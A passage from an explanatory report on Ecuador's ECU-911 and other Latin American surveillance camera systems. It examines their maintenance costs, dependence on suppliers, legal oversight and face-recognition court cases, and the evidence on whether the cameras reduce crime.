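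6,400 ÷ 4 = 1,600 new cameras a year

just to stay the same size. ECU-911's own spending in 2024 left no room for that:

| Type of spending | US dollars |
|---|---|
| Staff | 22.33 million |
| Goods and services, including repairs | 6.35 million |
| Other running costs | 0.54 million |
| Durable goods | 0 |
| Total | 29.22 million |

The agency had budgeted $202,650 for durable goods and spent none of it. Its head office spent $278,520 on maintaining and repairing computer equipment and $80,509 on spare parts, together less than it spent on insurance. The $6.35 million includes an unspecified amount for repairs at the regional centres. If ECU-911 spent all $6.35 million on replacement every year, it would take almost 38 years to match the original $240 million loan.

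ECU-911 also had almost no money in the separate investment budget that governments normally use for large projects. Ministerio de Finanzas' *Proforma del Presupuesto General del Estado* (2025), Ecuador's draft budget, lists no investment money for the agency at 30 June 2025 and proposes four cents for the year, presumably as placeholders to keep budget lines open. The interior ministry's investment figure was $70 million. Other public bodies can still buy equipment for ECU-911, as Quito did, but the agency had no funds of its own to change supplier.

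The service suffered less than some accounts suggest. Autonomía Digital writes that more than 17% of the cameras stopped working from 2022. It gives no source, and the number appears to be Pamela Aguirre's 2021 figure for cameras past their useful life, many of which may still have worked. The same article says CEIEC reduced its support in this period, although the support contract had ended in 2018.

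ECU-911 reported that its platform, including calls, video and the phone app, was available 97.93% of the time in the last quarter of 2024, above its target of 96.5%. That is equivalent to about half an hour of downtime a day, which is respectable for ageing equipment. But the agency measured this itself, and a centre could have serious problems that don't show up in a national average.

After Guayaquil's city government stopped helping to run the local emergency centre, the centre in neighbouring Samborondón took over most of its calls. Operators there blamed the resulting backlog partly on platform errors and partly on overwork, according to Primicias' *ECU-911 registra desborde de llamadas tras retiro de central de emergencias*.

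The camera counts also suggest gradual wear. ECU-911 had about 6,400 cameras, according to the researchers' 2023 study, and reported 5,560 connected to its platform at the end of 2024. Clavijo reported more than 6,000 in November 2026. The counts may not cover the same cameras, but they are too high for a network in collapse.

### Renting cameras from a local company

Guayaquil tried to avoid owning equipment that would wear out. In August 2022 it hired Telconet, an Ecuadorian telecoms company, to provide 15,000 cameras as a service for $29.5 million, according to Primicias' *Municipio actualiza contrato con Telconet para sistema de videovigilancia*. The contract makes Telconet responsible for maintenance, camera replacement and the software that analyses the video.

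The price is about $1,970 per camera. At that rate, 6,400 cameras for ECU-911 would cost about $12.6 million, nearly twice what the agency spent on everything except staff in 2024. This estimate is rough, because a national contract would have different terms and the price does not include a new system for emergency calls and dispatch.

Guayaquil still depended on its supplier even though it rented its system from a local company, Telconet. In Primicias' *Telconet, al borde de una multa por sistema de vigilancia*, a city official said that without the analytics software the city would need huge halls and thousands of people to watch the cameras. Primicias' *Tras dos años, la videovigilancia con inteligencia artificial de Telconet* reports that two years into the contract, the software could mistake a wave for someone aiming a revolver, and the city was relying on Telconet to retrain it.

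The city had some leverage because at that point it had not yet accepted an invoice or paid. It was also working out how to test the analytics before paying for them. In February 2024 the two sides had announced an updated contract with 70 more functions at no extra cost. Governments that borrow to buy a system have less leverage, because they owe the bank whether or not the cameras work. Bolivia will be repaying the first BOL-110 loan until 2031, long after most of the original cameras are likely to have worn out.

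### Pressure from Washington

The US Treasury sanctioned CEIEC in November 2020 for helping Maduro's government undermine democracy in Venezuela, including through digital surveillance of its opponents. The sanctions also affected Ecuador, which uses the US dollar, because dollar payments usually pass through American banks, which are barred from handling money for a sanctioned company. Álvarez-Velasco and Vila-Seoane found that the sanctions made it harder for Ecuador to negotiate a new support contract with CEIEC. The sanctions cannot have caused the original break, because support had ended almost two years before they were imposed.

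Ecuador kept CEIEC's platform after the sanctions. The sanctions therefore cut the country off from the company best able to repair the system and did not provide a replacement.

Venezuela also kept its equipment. Azpúrua and Puyosa take CEIEC's continued operations there as a sign that it got around the sanctions, but their account lists no dated work by the company after 2020. Equipment that CEIEC installed earlier could keep running without the company's help. The evidence of continued supply is stronger for Hikvision and Dahua, which are on a separate US trade blacklist. The state of Trujillo acquired Dahua cameras in 2024, and that December a Caracas city foundation began installing Hikvision emergency buttons. The blacklist restricts what American companies may sell to the two manufacturers, but it doesn't stop the manufacturers from selling cameras to Venezuela.

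Álvarez-Velasco and Vila-Seoane report that in January 2021 Ecuador signed a financing agreement with the US government for a $3.5 billion loan on favourable terms, on condition that it kept Huawei's 5G technology out of its market. They cite a press article from 14 January, six days before Donald Trump's first term ended, so carrying out the deal would have fallen largely to the Biden administration. They record no payment and no formal exclusion of Huawei. The agreement is therefore evidence of what the US government wanted, but US payment records and Ecuador's 5G licences would be needed to show what either side did.

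Even full compliance with the reported condition would have left ECU-911 almost unchanged. The condition did not require Ecuador to remove the cameras or dispatch software, which were already in place and did not depend on 5G, a standard for mobile phone networks.

In 2026, after Maduro's removal, the Trump administration made a much broader demand of Venezuela, telling Delcy Rodríguez's government to cut ties with China, Russia, Iran and Cuba. Some changes came quickly. Under energy deals signed on 7 January, the United States could replace Russia as the supplier of the diluents that Venezuela needs to process its heavy crude oil. By the end of the month, nearly 2,000 Cuban personnel had reportedly left.

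The surveillance systems did not change in the same way. Azpúrua and Puyosa found them fully operational on 12 February, and VEN911 kept adding cameras during the year. This may be partly because command software is harder to replace than diluent, since new software has to work with existing cameras, archives and staff. Rodríguez's government also had a political reason to keep the systems, because they helped it stay in control.

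### Political influence or expensive repairs?

A supplier's government could exploit a country's dependence by threatening to stop repairs. Accounts of ECU-911 describe no such threat, and Ecuador did not act as if it were under threat. Under Moreno, it borrowed from the International Monetary Fund again, accepted US military operations on its territory and let CEIEC's contract lapse. It also joined China's Belt and Road infrastructure programme in 2018, but the researchers do not connect that decision with ECU-911.

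China probably had more leverage through the loan than through the software, because the lender held some of Ecuador's oil income as security. CEIEC's leverage was commercial, and the company seems to have lost the customer by asking too high a price.

Chinese influence is harder to rule out in Venezuela. Azpúrua and Puyosa argue that expelling Chinese companies would seriously disrupt the country's surveillance. If they are right, Rodríguez has a reason to protect her relationship with China even if Beijing never asks for anything. But this incentive does not establish that surveillance equipment has changed any decision in China's favour.

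The United States made the most explicit attempts to use the choice of supplier as a political tool, through the loan condition, the sanctions and the demand on Caracas. Chinese officials may also have applied pressure, more quietly. But for the best-documented systems, the proven effects of dependence are higher prices, delayed upgrades and ageing equipment.

That problem can occur without Chinese technology. In Sinaloa, most of the cameras had stopped working by the end of Seguritech's contract. In late 2023, Quito's city security chief, Carolina Andrade, said that the capital's cameras and alarms were uncoordinated and that some used old technology, according to Primicias' *Municipio de Quito enfrenta la inseguridad con cámaras y alarmas dañadas*. Poor maintenance can also shift control between levels of government. The interior ministry took over Quito's camera centre in August 2026,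 partly because of stalled contracts.

### Would an American or Israeli supplier be different?

Autonomía Digital writes that Ecuador's security strategies increasingly use American and Israeli technology alongside the Chinese equipment, and calls this a "dual dependency". It names no contracts, so the size of the change is unclear, but the term is useful because new products are often added to older systems. Venezuela discussed a similar arrangement, in which Belarusian software would analyse video from its largely Chinese camera network. If it had gone ahead, fixing a fault could have required help from companies in two countries.

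An American or Israeli company can also keep its code secret, raise its price or discontinue a product. Its government can interrupt support as well. US sanctions can force an American company to abandon a foreign customer, and Israel controls exports of some surveillance technology. An American supplier may well be the safer choice for a government on good terms with Washington, but relations can worsen before the contract ends. Ecuador's relations with the United States changed direction twice in the decade after 2008.

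Using several suppliers limits the power of any one of them, but makes their systems harder to connect. According to Autonomía Digital, several Ecuadorian municipalities have built their own systems, mostly with Chinese technology, that exchange little data. In August 2024, ECU-911 issued rules for connecting other public and private systems to its platform. Shared technical rules can make it easier to replace one supplier at a time, if more than one company can meet them.

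A government's ability to change supplier depends more on the contract than on the supplier's nationality. The government needs the right to export its data in a format other products can read, and to hire another company for repairs. It also needs engineers who have changed and rebuilt the software themselves. Before making the final payment, it could test whether a switch is possible by asking a rival company to rebuild the program from the delivered code and run one command centre on it for a month.

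## What oversight existed, and what did courts and regulators achieve?

Contract terms that let a government change supplier protect only the buyer. The people on camera need someone outside the police who can inspect the system and, if necessary, stop it.

Outsiders can check a system at eight points. Before a government buys, an open tender lets rivals and auditors question the deal, a specific law can limit what the cameras may be used for, and an impact assessment sets out the risks to privacy and other rights while the government can still choose something else. Once the cameras are running, a data protection authority can investigate complaints, and judges can decide whether agents may follow a particular person. An access log records who watched or searched for what, and auditors can compare those searches with the cases said to justify them. Public reports show how many people the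 police stopped and how many of them were misidentified.

The countries that bought CEIEC's national systems do badly on most of these checks:

| Check | Ecuador | Venezuela | Bolivia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procurement | Chinese loan fixed the supplier | Contract not public | Public laws approved the loans; supply contract not public |
| Law on the cameras | Bill before the Assembly in June 2026 | None known | Law 264, with no limit on storage |
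| Prior impact assessment | None known | None known | None known |
| Data protection authority | Yes | None known | None known |
| Judge's approval | In dispute at the Constitutional Court | Not needed in practice | Law 264 does not mention it |
| Access logs open to outsiders | No | No | No |
| Independent audit of use | None known | None known | None known |
| Public reporting | Calls, cameras and spending | Selected totals | Very little |

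Some of these documents may exist without the public knowing. For example, video management software usually keeps a log of its users, so Ecuador's government could probably find out who watched a given camera last month.

### Data protection laws and their security exceptions

Ecuador has the strongest privacy law of the three. Its data protection law took effect in May 2021, and the penalties took effect two years later. The superintendent who enforces the law took office in 2024, twelve years after ECU-911 began operating.

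Article 2 of the law excludes databases that state bodies keep to prevent, detect or prosecute crime. It also excludes data governed by other laws on state security, although officials must still respect the principles of legality, necessity and proportionality. ECU-911 handles both medical emergencies and crimes, so the superintendent has a clear claim to supervise its medical calls but a much weaker one to supervise its street video, which is the subject of the political accusations.

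As of 2026, Venezuela and Bolivia still appear to have no general data protection law. Both constitutions let people ask a court to make the state show, correct or delete data it holds on them. But each person has to bring their own case, and in Venezuela that means suing a government whose courts have jailed people over WhatsApp messages.

Paraguay passed its first general data protection law, Law 7593, in November 2025, about seven years after police there began using face recognition. Brazil's 2018 law exempts data that the state uses only for public security, so the national data protection authority, the ANPD, has limited power over police cameras.

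### What the Inter-American Court requires

The closest thing to a regional standard comes from *CAJAR v. Colombia*, which the Inter-American Court of Human Rights decided on 18 October 2023. Colombian intelligence agencies had spied for years on members of CAJAR, a lawyers' collective that represents victims of state violence.

The court held that intelligence work must have a clear legal basis and be necessary and proportionate to a legitimate aim. Agents need a judge's approval in advance to track a specific person or search closed databases of personal data. Agencies must document what they do, including who logged in to their electronic systems, and an independent civilian body must oversee their work. The court also recognized a right to informational self-determination, which lets people find out what data an agency holds on them and have it corrected or deleted, subject to narrow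 exceptions.

Under this standard, an Ecuadorian agent would probably need a judge's approval to follow a critic from one ECU-911 camera to the next, but an operator watching a junction for robberies would not. The case was about intelligence agencies, so governments can argue over how far it applies to an ordinary police command centre. The ruling binds Colombia directly, and judges in other countries that accept the court's authority, including Ecuador and Bolivia, are supposed to take it into account. Venezuela left the underlying treaty in 2013, and lawyers dispute whether an opposition-led legislature validly rejoined it in 2019.

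### Buenos Aires: a list of fugitives with the wrong people on it

A court had already applied similar ideas to street cameras in Buenos Aires. In 2019 the city began comparing the faces of passers-by with a national list of fugitives. It hired the Argentine firm Danaide without a tender, and the matching software reportedly came from Russia's NTechLab. Abel (2026), in *Controles al reconocimiento facial*, recalls that the city's head of government, Horacio Rodríguez Larreta, promised at the launch to use the system only to find people wanted by the courts. A ministerial resolution made this binding and required officials to destroy the data once a warrant had lapsed.

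The list, known as CONARC, was unreliable. A 2020 update cut it from 46,000 records to 33,000, according to the court file cited by Amnesty International. The official in charge of the list said that using it for face recognition could produce false positives because the data supplied to the list contained errors.

Biometric Update's *Buenos Aires’ controversial facial recognition network remains in limbo* reports that Guillermo Ibarrola spent about a week in jail because the authorities had confused him with a suspect of the same name. The software may well have recognised his face correctly and matched it to a record wrongly linked to him. Biometric Update's *Buenos Aires’s facial recognition system to be examined by court* cites a Wired investigation that found 140 database errors that led to wrongful police checks or arrests.

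ODIA, an Argentine group that works on law and technology, sued the city in 2020, and the human rights organisation CELS joined the case. According to the trial judgment, *O.D.I.A. y otros contra GCBA sobre amparo* (2022), ODIA challenged the 2019 resolution and a later city law that also provided for "preventive" and "forensic" systems. The lawsuit gave the plaintiffs evidence from inside the system, a kind of evidence that researchers in Ecuador and Venezuela have never had.

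The city got the system's photographs of people on the list from the national identity registry. Amnesty International reports that the city retrieved biometric data about ten million times, although the list never exceeded about 40,000 people in the period the court examined. Biometric Update reports that officials accessed the records of seven million people, including the president and members of the Supreme Court. That is more than twice the city's population. Both figures can be right because officials could look up the same person more than once.

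A technical examination found that officials had added 15,459 people to the search system who were not on the fugitive list, so no court order justified looking for them. This is stronger evidence of illegal searches than the retrieval of people's photographs, which does not prove that the cameras looked for them. Canal Abierto's *Revés judicial para el Gran Hermano porteño* (2023) quotes Tomás Griffa, a lawyer at CELS, who explained that the law allowed the city to search only for fugitives on that list. The available accounts do not establish who most of the 15,459 people were or why officials had added them. Biometric Update reports that officials collected data on journalists, politicians and activists, which is a serious abuse even if no camera ever followed them.

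### The Buenos Aires rulings

Judge Roberto Gallardo was the first to stop the system, in April 2022. He acted on a complaint from a woman police had detained even though she should not have been on the list, and called the city's conduct "illegitimate and arbitrary", according to La Nación's *La justicia obligó al gobierno porteño a suspender el sistema de reconocimiento*. That July, the city's highest court removed Gallardo from the case and accepted the city's appeal against his order, La Nación reported.

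Despite his removal, another judge, Elena Liberatori, ruled on 7 September 2022 that the way the city had introduced the system was unconstitutional. The US think tank Future of Privacy Forum, in *Judge declares Buenos Aires’ Fugitive Facial Recognition System Unconstitutional*, considers this one of very few rulings anywhere to treat privacy as a right that people hold collectively. This matters because people whose faces are scanned without finding a match never learn of it, so they have little reason to sue on their own.

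Liberatori allowed face recognition to operate only if the oversight bodies required by city law were set up and doing their job, according to *Buenos Aires Face Recognition System Declared Unconstitutional* (2022), by the Argentine law firm Marval. In April 2023 an appeal court upheld her decision and barred the city from restarting the system until it had met a series of requirements, according to CELS (2023).

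Costa points out in *Sistema de Reconocimiento Facial de Prófugos* that the appeal ruling did not examine how the city bought the software or the professional secrecy surrounding it. A city could therefore meet the judges' conditions and still run a program that no independent expert has inspected.

The system remained off in August 2026, when Amnesty International published its report. Amnesty dates the system's use to 2019 and 2020, so the courts may have prevented a dormant system from restarting rather than stopped one in active use. The order has still changed the city's behaviour. In November 2025 the city bought a licence for Clearview AI, the American face-search service. Four months later it told Amnesty that, because of the court orders, neither the city government nor the city police was using it. That answer did not cover the city's public prosecutors, who had bought Clearview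 separately in June 2025.

The city has meanwhile kept expanding its surveillance system. Amnesty counted almost $48 million in surveillance-related purchases in 2025, including equipment for 850 camera points with a total of 3,400 cameras. If a court lifts the ban, the city will be able to scan far more streets than it could in 2019. The ruling also applies only within the city, and Brodersen reported in December 2025 that several Argentine provinces were going ahead with similar systems.

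### São Paulo: one court, two answers

Challenges to face recognition in São Paulo had mixed results. The clearest win was against ViaQuatro, the private operator of metro line 4, which had used cameras to study passengers' faces for advertising. The consumer organisation Idec sued in 2018. In the judgment, the trial judge, Conceição, listed seven stations where the company had installed the technology.

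The main question was whether ViaQuatro could study passengers' faces without their consent, according to Columbia Global Freedom of Expression's *O caso das câmeras de reconhecimento facial no Metrô de São Paulo* (2022). In May 2021 Conceição ruled against the company and ordered it to pay R$100,000. Both sides appealed, and on 10 May 2023 the state's Court of Justice raised the amount to R$500,000 (about $100,000), Idec (2023) announced. The sum is small for a metro operator, but the ruling made it riskier for any company to study customers' faces without asking.

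In the other metro case, which concerned security, public defenders and civil society groups sued the state-owned metro company in 2022 to protect its four million daily passengers (Intervozes, *Lawsuit calls for a ban on the use of facial recognition technologies*). In March a judge of the Tribunal de Justiça do Estado de São Paulo (2022) heard their request to stop the system from using face recognition. The resulting injunction allowed the company to install the equipment but not to use it for face recognition.

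According to an appeal decision signed by the judge Maria Laura Tavares in April 2022, the company argued that identifying faces was a minor function, which it would use only in specific cases such as a missing person, a crime on the metro or a judge's order. It also said that it would keep no database of particular people's images. It would have been useful to include these promises in the injunction, because the company could not then have dropped them on its own. Later that year the state's Court of Justice allowed the system to operate, according to the law firm BMA.

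The city of São Paulo paused the tender for Smart Sampa, its camera programme, in late 2022, saying it wanted to remove any doubt about the programme. In May 2023 Luis Manuel Fonseca Pires, a judge of the Tribunal de Justiça do Estado de São Paulo, suspended the tender over concerns about data protection and racial bias. He was ruling on a suit brought by Silvia Ferraro, a city councillor, and others.

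According to the suit, 90.5% of people arrested through face recognition in Brazil were Black, and the city's audit court had paid too little attention to discrimination when it reviewed the tender, J1 Diário reported. The figure alone cannot show whether the software was at fault, which would require comparing it with the racial make-up of the wanted list and of the people who walked past the cameras. The appeal court let the tender go ahead because it saw "no substantiated evidence" that the cameras would make discrimination worse, according to Biometric Update's *São Paulo to proceed with citywide facial recognition program*. The Court of Justice had raised ViaQuatro's penalty that same month.

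The appeal court's standard was almost impossible to meet, because cameras that were not yet running could not have produced the evidence. An impact assessment would have helped by making the city estimate the risk before it signed a contract, instead of leaving the councillor to prove it.

No court or regulator is known to have stopped or restricted Smart Sampa in 2025 or 2026. In early 2025, São Paulo state's Public Defender's Office recommended suspending face recognition during Carnival. Legislators responded with a motion in the state assembly condemning the recommendation and accusing the defenders of neglecting citizens' right to security when crowds are largest (Assembleia Legislativa do Estado de São Paulo, 2025).

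The ANPD has moved slowly. It held a public consultation on biometric data from 2 June to 1 August 2025, with 18 questions, some on face recognition (ANPD, 2025). The consultation was a step towards rules and did not state the authority's own position. The authority has had trouble even where its powers are clearer. According to the ANPD, the Paraná state government did not send the documents it requested about face recognition in public schools. The ANPD cited this lack of cooperation as a reason to take the case further.

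São Paulo does well on transparency because it publishes the results of its facial recognition alerts, including wrongful stops. The figures are the city's own and nobody outside it has audited them, but they are more than Paraguayans have been able to get in seven years of trying.

### Paraguay: seven years of asking

In July 2018 Paraguay's police and interior ministry presented a new camera system for the capital, Asunción, and its surroundings. It had 154 cameras, 44 of which could recognise faces. On 8 April 2019 Maricarmen Sequera, the director of the digital-rights group TEDIC, asked the ministry how it worked. She wanted to know, among other things:

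- where the cameras were;
- which databases the police compared faces with;
- which other institutions and companies could see the data;
- how long the police kept the data;
- how often the software made mistakes;
- whether anyone had assessed the effect on human rights.

The ministry answered within three weeks, sending links to the tender documents but withholding almost everything else as reserved security information. The full exchange appears in *Acceso a la información sobre tecnologías de vigilancia estatal*, the complaint that the lawyer Federico Legal (2026) and three organisations later brought against Paraguay.

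Sequera sued in July 2019 and lost within days, although the judge conceded that the ministry's resolution had not identified the law that made the information secret. An appeal court upheld the decision that August because she had not shown urgency or personal harm, as required for an *amparo*, an emergency lawsuit to protect constitutional rights. Paraguay's freedom of information law does not require anyone to give a reason for a request.

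The Supreme Court took nearly four years to correct this mistake. In August 2024 it annulled the appeal ruling for applying the wrong test, and TEDIC celebrated the result in *Landmark court ruling in Paraguay on access to information in facial recognition case*. But the Supreme Court sent the case to another appeal court without deciding whether the information was secret. That court refused access again on 17 December 2025, objecting that Sequera had not explained why she wanted the information. TEDIC's two later lawsuits, against the ministry and the police, also failed, according to TEDIC's *Not with my face*.

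On 19 June 2026, the US digital-rights group EFF, the regional human rights organisation CEJIL and TEDIC filed a complaint with the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights. They filed on the day of the deadline, six months after Sequera received the final ruling. EFF says they asked the commission to make Paraguay release the information, publish details of future surveillance purchases and assess the effect on human rights before buying. The commission can make recommendations and refer a case to the Inter-American Court, but this usually takes years. It had not made a decision by late 2026.

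The procurement records partly explain why outsiders want to examine the camera system. Paraguay paid for the cameras from a telecoms fund meant mainly to bring phone and internet services to poor and rural areas. The telecoms regulator, which runs the fund, published the tenders on its own website but not on the national procurement site. One company, TSV del Paraguay, won contracts worth about $7.8 million between 2018 and 2022. An installation report from April 2021 lists cameras at the ruling party's headquarters during a period of protests. Legal's complaint cites this as a sign that the government was watching protesters. The government could equally have been protecting an obvious target, and the access logs would help show which.

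### Do the reasons for secrecy hold up?

The most reasonable of the reasons Paraguay's officials gave for withholding details concerned camera locations. The police lawyer compared releasing the details to handing out the plans of a prison, and the second appeal court said that criminals could plan around a map. Anyone can see a street camera, and for its 2026 report, Amnesty's volunteers mapped those around Argentina's Congress from Google Street View images. But a passer-by cannot tell which of Asunción's cameras recognise faces, so a map marking the 44 that do could help a wanted person avoid them.

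This argument does not apply to most of what Sequera asked for. A robber gains nothing from knowing whether the police have assessed the effect on human rights, or which companies can open the database. Publishing an error rate might encourage a few fugitives, but London's police publish the match threshold and the number of alerts for each deployment, São Paulo publishes its threshold and its mistakes, and both still arrest people. The Paraguayan courts could have released the harmless parts and withheld the map, but according to Legal's complaint, they never considered the items separately.

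The police also cited a law that allows the head of the emergency service to release its records only on a judge's order. That law protects people who call for help, and it is a stretch to apply it to a software licence. Sequera then went to a judge, who cited the same law as a reason to refuse.

Government lawyers added that the National Defence Council had discussed the system and that its deliberations are secret. If discussion by the council were enough to make a document secret, officials could withhold any document by putting it on the council's agenda. The council can keep its discussions confidential while the ministry publishes the rules that came out of them.

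Secrecy can also hide poor results. Police records that TEDIC obtained show 137 face-recognition alerts between 2019 and 2023, only one of them in 2023. Secrecy has not kept people's data safe either. A leak from Paraguay's electoral authorities exposed the details of nearly seven million people, Lanza (2026) reports in *Digital surveillance and control spread across Latin America under governments of all stripes*.

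Argentina's national security ministry made a similar argument in June 2025, when it cited national security in refusing to tell Amnesty how it processes and stores images from police drones. But in February 2026 the federal police released a video, filmed at a demonstration, in which officers explained that such images help with face recognition and identifying individuals.

### Why oversight worked in Buenos Aires

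Buenos Aires had a precise rule that let the city search only for people on one list, so an expert could compare two databases and count 15,459 violations. Ecuador's planners wanted their system to serve "integral security", a purpose so broad that it is hard to prove any use of a camera falls outside it. Bolivia's Law 264 is nearly as broad, because it covers minor infractions as well as crimes.

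The judges in Buenos Aires also examined the records. The facts that made the case famous all came from evidence gathered during the lawsuit and would not have appeared in promotional material or ministers' speeches. Paraguay's courts denied access to the basic information a plaintiff would need to bring a similar case. São Paulo's appeal court asked for proof of harm before there were any records to examine.

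The purpose of the cameras also mattered. ViaQuatro wanted to sell advertising and could not claim that its cameras caught criminals. When a government argues that its cameras do, judges tend to be much more cautious about restricting them. Data protection laws also often exempt the police. The plaintiffs in Buenos Aires overcame this partly because they could point to people like Ibarrola, who was jailed by mistake because of the system.

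Ximena Cuzcano, an analyst at Derechos Digitales, told Lanza that surveillance practices "are not so different between authoritarian and more democratic regimes". This is largely true of the systems governments buy, but much less true of citizens' ability to challenge them. Argentine judges kept the capital's face-recognition system off for more than four years, against the city government's wishes. A Venezuelan group that tried the same with VEN911 would need a court willing to order the interior ministry to hand over its logs, and nothing in the country's recent history suggests that such a court exists.

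## Have the systems reduced crime?

Governments defend street cameras, in court and at election time, by saying that they reduce crime. The best-known figure for any of these systems comes from the People's Daily, the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper. In *Chinese technology improves Ecuador’s emergency-reaction capability*, written after the earthquake of April 2016, Li and Wang reported that Ecuador's crime rate had dropped by 24% after ECU-911 came into service. They attributed the figure to Ecuador's security ministry and statistics institute, but did not specify which crimes it covered or which years it compared, so readers could not check it.

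In January 2018, Biometric Update's *Ecuador tackles crime with Chinese facial recognition technology* credited the same 24% fall in crime to face recognition and other monitoring technology, citing the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. Li and Wang had not mentioned face recognition. According to the article, Ecuador used it in the city of Cuenca and at the airports of Quito and Guayaquil, which is far too little to explain a nationwide fall in crime. The article also dated ECU-911's installation to November 2016, almost five years after it happened.

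Even if the 24% is accurate, a before-and-after comparison can't separate the system's effect from the effects of everything else that changed in the same years. Much else changed in Ecuador. Pontón Cevallos, Rivera Vélez and Amores Leime (2020), in *El giro punitivo y la reducción del homicidio en Ecuador, 2009-2018*, list gun control, police and court reform, new prisons and a new penal law. They found some statistical links between tougher enforcement and the fall in homicides, but did not claim that one directly caused the other. The interior minister who announced the 2016 figures credited a 40% increase in police officers as well as the 911 service and cameras, according to CuencaHighLife's *Ecuador’s murder rate is second lowest in Latin America*.

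Correa's government also made peace with some of the gangs. It in effect recognised groups such as the Latin Kings and the Ñetas as civil society organisations in exchange for less violence, according to ACLED (2025), a group that collects data on conflict. The Inter-American Development Bank's *Inside Ecuador's Surprising Gang Violence Strategy* concludes that this worked, based on research that included 60 interviews with gang leaders. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Lessons from Ecuador’s Legalisation of Street Gangs* adds that the policy would not have worked without police reform and taxes that redistributed wealth.

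Andrade De Santiago, Ponce and Pontón Cevallos (2021) estimated that Ecuador's security reforms prevented around 11,743 homicides between 2011 and 2016. To estimate what would have happened without the reforms, they used a synthetic control, a weighted mix of comparable places whose homicide rate had followed Ecuador's before the reforms. The estimate covers a whole package of security policies, so it does not show how much ECU-911 contributed, if anything.

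Changes in recording can also distort the comparison. A single emergency number makes crimes easier to report, so recorded crime may rise while actual crime falls. Homicides are harder to miss, but sources still disagree on the rate. The IDB article gives 15.35 per 100,000 people for 2011. InSight Crime's *How Ecuador Is Lowering Its Murder Rate*, which first appeared on another IDB blog, gives over 22 for the same year and 8.3 for 2014. The fall to 8.3 is 46% from the IDB article's 2011 figure and more than 60% from InSight Crime's.

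### A homicide rate that fell, then rose ninefold

Ecuador's homicide rate began falling before the first ECU-911 centre opened in February 2012; Pontón Cevallos and colleagues place the peak in 2009. Primicias' *Homicidios suben por primera vez desde 2010* traces the rate's fall to 2017 and reports the first significant rise in 2019. Primicias' *Ecuador cerró 2024 con la segunda peor tasa de muertes violentas* and *Boletín de homicidios intencionales en Ecuador 2025* (2026), from OECO, an observatory that studies organised crime, cover the worst years. Loaiza's *Ecuador registra 23 asesinatos diarios* (2026) gives a forecast for 2026 based on the first six months.

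| Year | Homicides per 100,000 people | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 17.5 | Primicias |
| 2011 | 15.4 | IDB |
| 2015 | 6.5 | Primicias |
| 2016 | 5.6 | CuencaHighLife |
| 2017 | 5.8 | Primicias |
| 2018 | 5.8 | Pontón Cevallos and colleagues |
| 2019 | 6.1 | Primicias |
| 2023 | 46.2 | Primicias |
| 2024 | 38.8 | Primicias |
| 2025 | 50.9 | OECO |
| 2026 | 45–50 (forecast) | Loaiza |

Ecuador's police had counted 7,026 violent deaths in 2026 by mid-November, 11.5% fewer than a year earlier, according to The Rio Times' *Ecuador Killings Fall 11.5% as Attacks Go On* (2026). At that pace the year would end with about 8,000, or roughly 44 per 100,000 people.

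ECU-911 was running throughout the period from 2016 to 2025, when the murder rate rose from a low level to nine times as high, so neither year's rate proves that the system prevented or caused murder. ACLED attributes the rise to weaker institutions, a stagnant economy and changes in international drug trafficking. The government blamed fighting between gangs that had splintered after losing their leaders, Alexandra Valencia reported for Reuters in January 2026. ECU-911's ageing equipment may have contributed slightly to the rise, but the network still had thousands of working cameras.

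Homicides might have risen even faster without the cameras. But OECO found that seven in ten murders in 2025 took place in public, where cameras could in principle have filmed them. It also suggested that these killings were partly meant to intimidate, which would give the killers less reason than pickpockets to avoid cameras.

### Emergency response is a separate benefit

The evidence that ECU-911 helps people in emergencies is stronger than the evidence that it reduces crime. People can call one number for help, and the system handled about ten million emergencies in its first five years. Most of that help would have mattered to callers whether or not crime fell, and faster ambulances are a good reason to pay for a command centre.

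The evidence on speed is weaker than that on volume. Li and Wang wrote that 87% of local police could respond within three minutes and more than half would arrive within ten, whereas the process used to take more than two and a half hours. They did not explain what counted as a response or whether the old figure came from cities or remote villages. A useful comparison would give typical arrival times for the same kinds of emergency in the same places, before and after the centres opened.

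Some services help with both emergencies and crime. For example, taxi drivers could press a red button that sent their location and live video to the police. That might save a driver during a robbery and also lead to an arrest.

The system's hardest test was the magnitude 7.8 earthquake of 16 April 2016. According to Li and Wang, CEIEC's employees reached the Quito command centre within ten minutes and restored communications half an hour later. Officials then received video, live updates and information on where resources were. This plausibly saved lives, as Li and Wang claim, but there is no published estimate of how many. Their account also implies that communications had failed when people most needed them, and that the supplier's staff repaired them. Ecuador let CEIEC's support contract lapse less than three years later.

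### Cameras in Medellín

The best causal evidence in the region comes from two cities. In early 2013, Medellín, Colombia, chose 587 high-crime spots for new cameras without ranking them. It installed 448 cameras over the next two years, in an order that depended largely on permits, power and internet connections. Some spots therefore got cameras earlier than others for reasons that had little to do with crime.

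Gómez, Mejía and Tobón (2020), in *The Deterrent Effect of Surveillance Cameras on Crime*, used this accident of timing. They divided the neighbourhoods around the chosen spots into squares 70 metres wide and tracked crime reports in each from January 2012 to July 2015. They then took the change in crime reports in squares near a new camera and subtracted the change in squares without one nearby, the same method Rodríguez used with food boxes in Venezuela.

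Reported crime fell by 19% within 120 metres of a new camera, with property crime down 17% and violent crime down 26%. The areas compared had followed similar crime trends before the cameras were installed, which makes it more likely that the cameras caused the difference.

The police do not seem to have achieved this by catching more criminals. The city kept 12 operators on each shift as it added cameras, so each operator had 69 to watch instead of 32. Arrests did not clearly change within 120 metres of the cameras, though they fell by 11% in the closest squares. IDB's *Video Surveillance Cameras in Medellín* also highlights this fall in its summary of the study's 2021 version. Gómez and colleagues conclude that the cameras deterred crime.

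The study found no overall increase in crime between 120 and 300 metres from the cameras. But between 180 and 240 metres, violent crime rose by 11% and property crime fell by 7%. Displacement is also hard to detect, because a few crimes that move from one square may scatter over many others. Crime that moved more than 300 metres could have ended up in the comparison squares and made the cameras look more effective than they were.

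The 19% also applies only near the cameras. Gómez and colleagues estimate that the new cameras prevented about 67 crimes a month. The 22,571 squares in their study area averaged 0.039 reported crimes a month each, or about 880 in total, so the cameras reduced crime in the area by roughly 7%. ECU-911 had about 4,600 cameras for all of Ecuador in 2016, so even if they were as effective as Medellín's, they could not have produced a 24% fall nationwide by themselves.

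The researchers also calculated that spending $10,000 on a camera that lasted five years would prevent 0.68 crimes, while spending it on extra police patrols would prevent 0.74. But the camera figure counts only the crimes prevented in one square, and each camera covers several. Dividing their total of 67 crimes prevented a month among 448 cameras gives about nine per camera over five years. That makes cameras look much better value than patrols, though this estimate leaves out the cost of maintenance, which many cities have found cameras need.

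### Montevideo's cameras and patrols

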